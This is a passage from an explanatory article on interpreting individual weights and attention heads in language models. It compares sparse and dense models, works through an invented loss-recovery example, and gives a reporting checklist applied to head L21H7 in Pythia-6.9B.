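The percentages cover a sample of nonzero weights. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract of the same work, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the middle column. The strictest test cuts those figures by about half for sparse models and by much more for dense ones. Changing the language model that writes the conditions shifted the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the models.

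Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled weights from MLP layers rather than attention heads, and their conditions describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. A readable part can also mislead. Drori (*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, 2026) replicated the main results of Gao and colleagues and found evidence that the small circuits extracted by their method do not reflect what the full model computes. That criticism concerns circuits pruned for one narrow task, but the tests in the table ran inside the full models on general text.

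The low pass rate for Pythia-70M suggests that describing individual weights would not help much with L21H7, which is also in a dense model. But the two scores could work for a whole head. In an invented example, a model's normal loss is 2.500, and zeroing a head raises it to 2.520. If the loss is 2.508 when the head stays on only for questions about organizations, the recovery score is 0.6. If the loss is 2.512 when the head stays on only for other text, the inverse score is 0.4. The description "matters for questions about organizations" then fails because the head has too much effect on other text. This test measures prediction and coverage together, though the result depends on how common such questions are in the sample.

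### A reporting checklist

Anyone who claims to have interpreted a head should report each of the four criteria separately, along with how they chose and decoded the head. The last column shows how much of this information is available for L21H7:

| Item | What to report | L21H7 in Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | How many heads the researcher considered, and why this one | One of 1,024; some of the six decoded heads stood out for varying between categories |
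| Decoding | The matrix, the read or write side, both signs and the number of directions | The side and the embedding matrix are uncertain |
| Coherence | Blind ratings or intruder accuracy, beside random directions and other heads | Themes judged by eye, with no baseline |
| Prediction | Results on new text, including cases where nothing should happen | Not tested |
| Coverage | The share of the head's effect that the description accounts for, on the domain and on general text | Not measured |
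| Replacement | The change in output, beside zeroing the head and using a wrong replacement | Not tried |

Campregher and colleagues therefore have a token list that appears coherent and a weak direct effect on questions about organizations, but no measurement connecting them. If blind raters found 26 of 40 intruders in L21H7's lists and 9 of 40 in random ones, this would fill in only the coherence row. Deleting the head's themed directions and rebuilding its output from its decoded words, as already proposed, would supply the figures for coverage and replacement.
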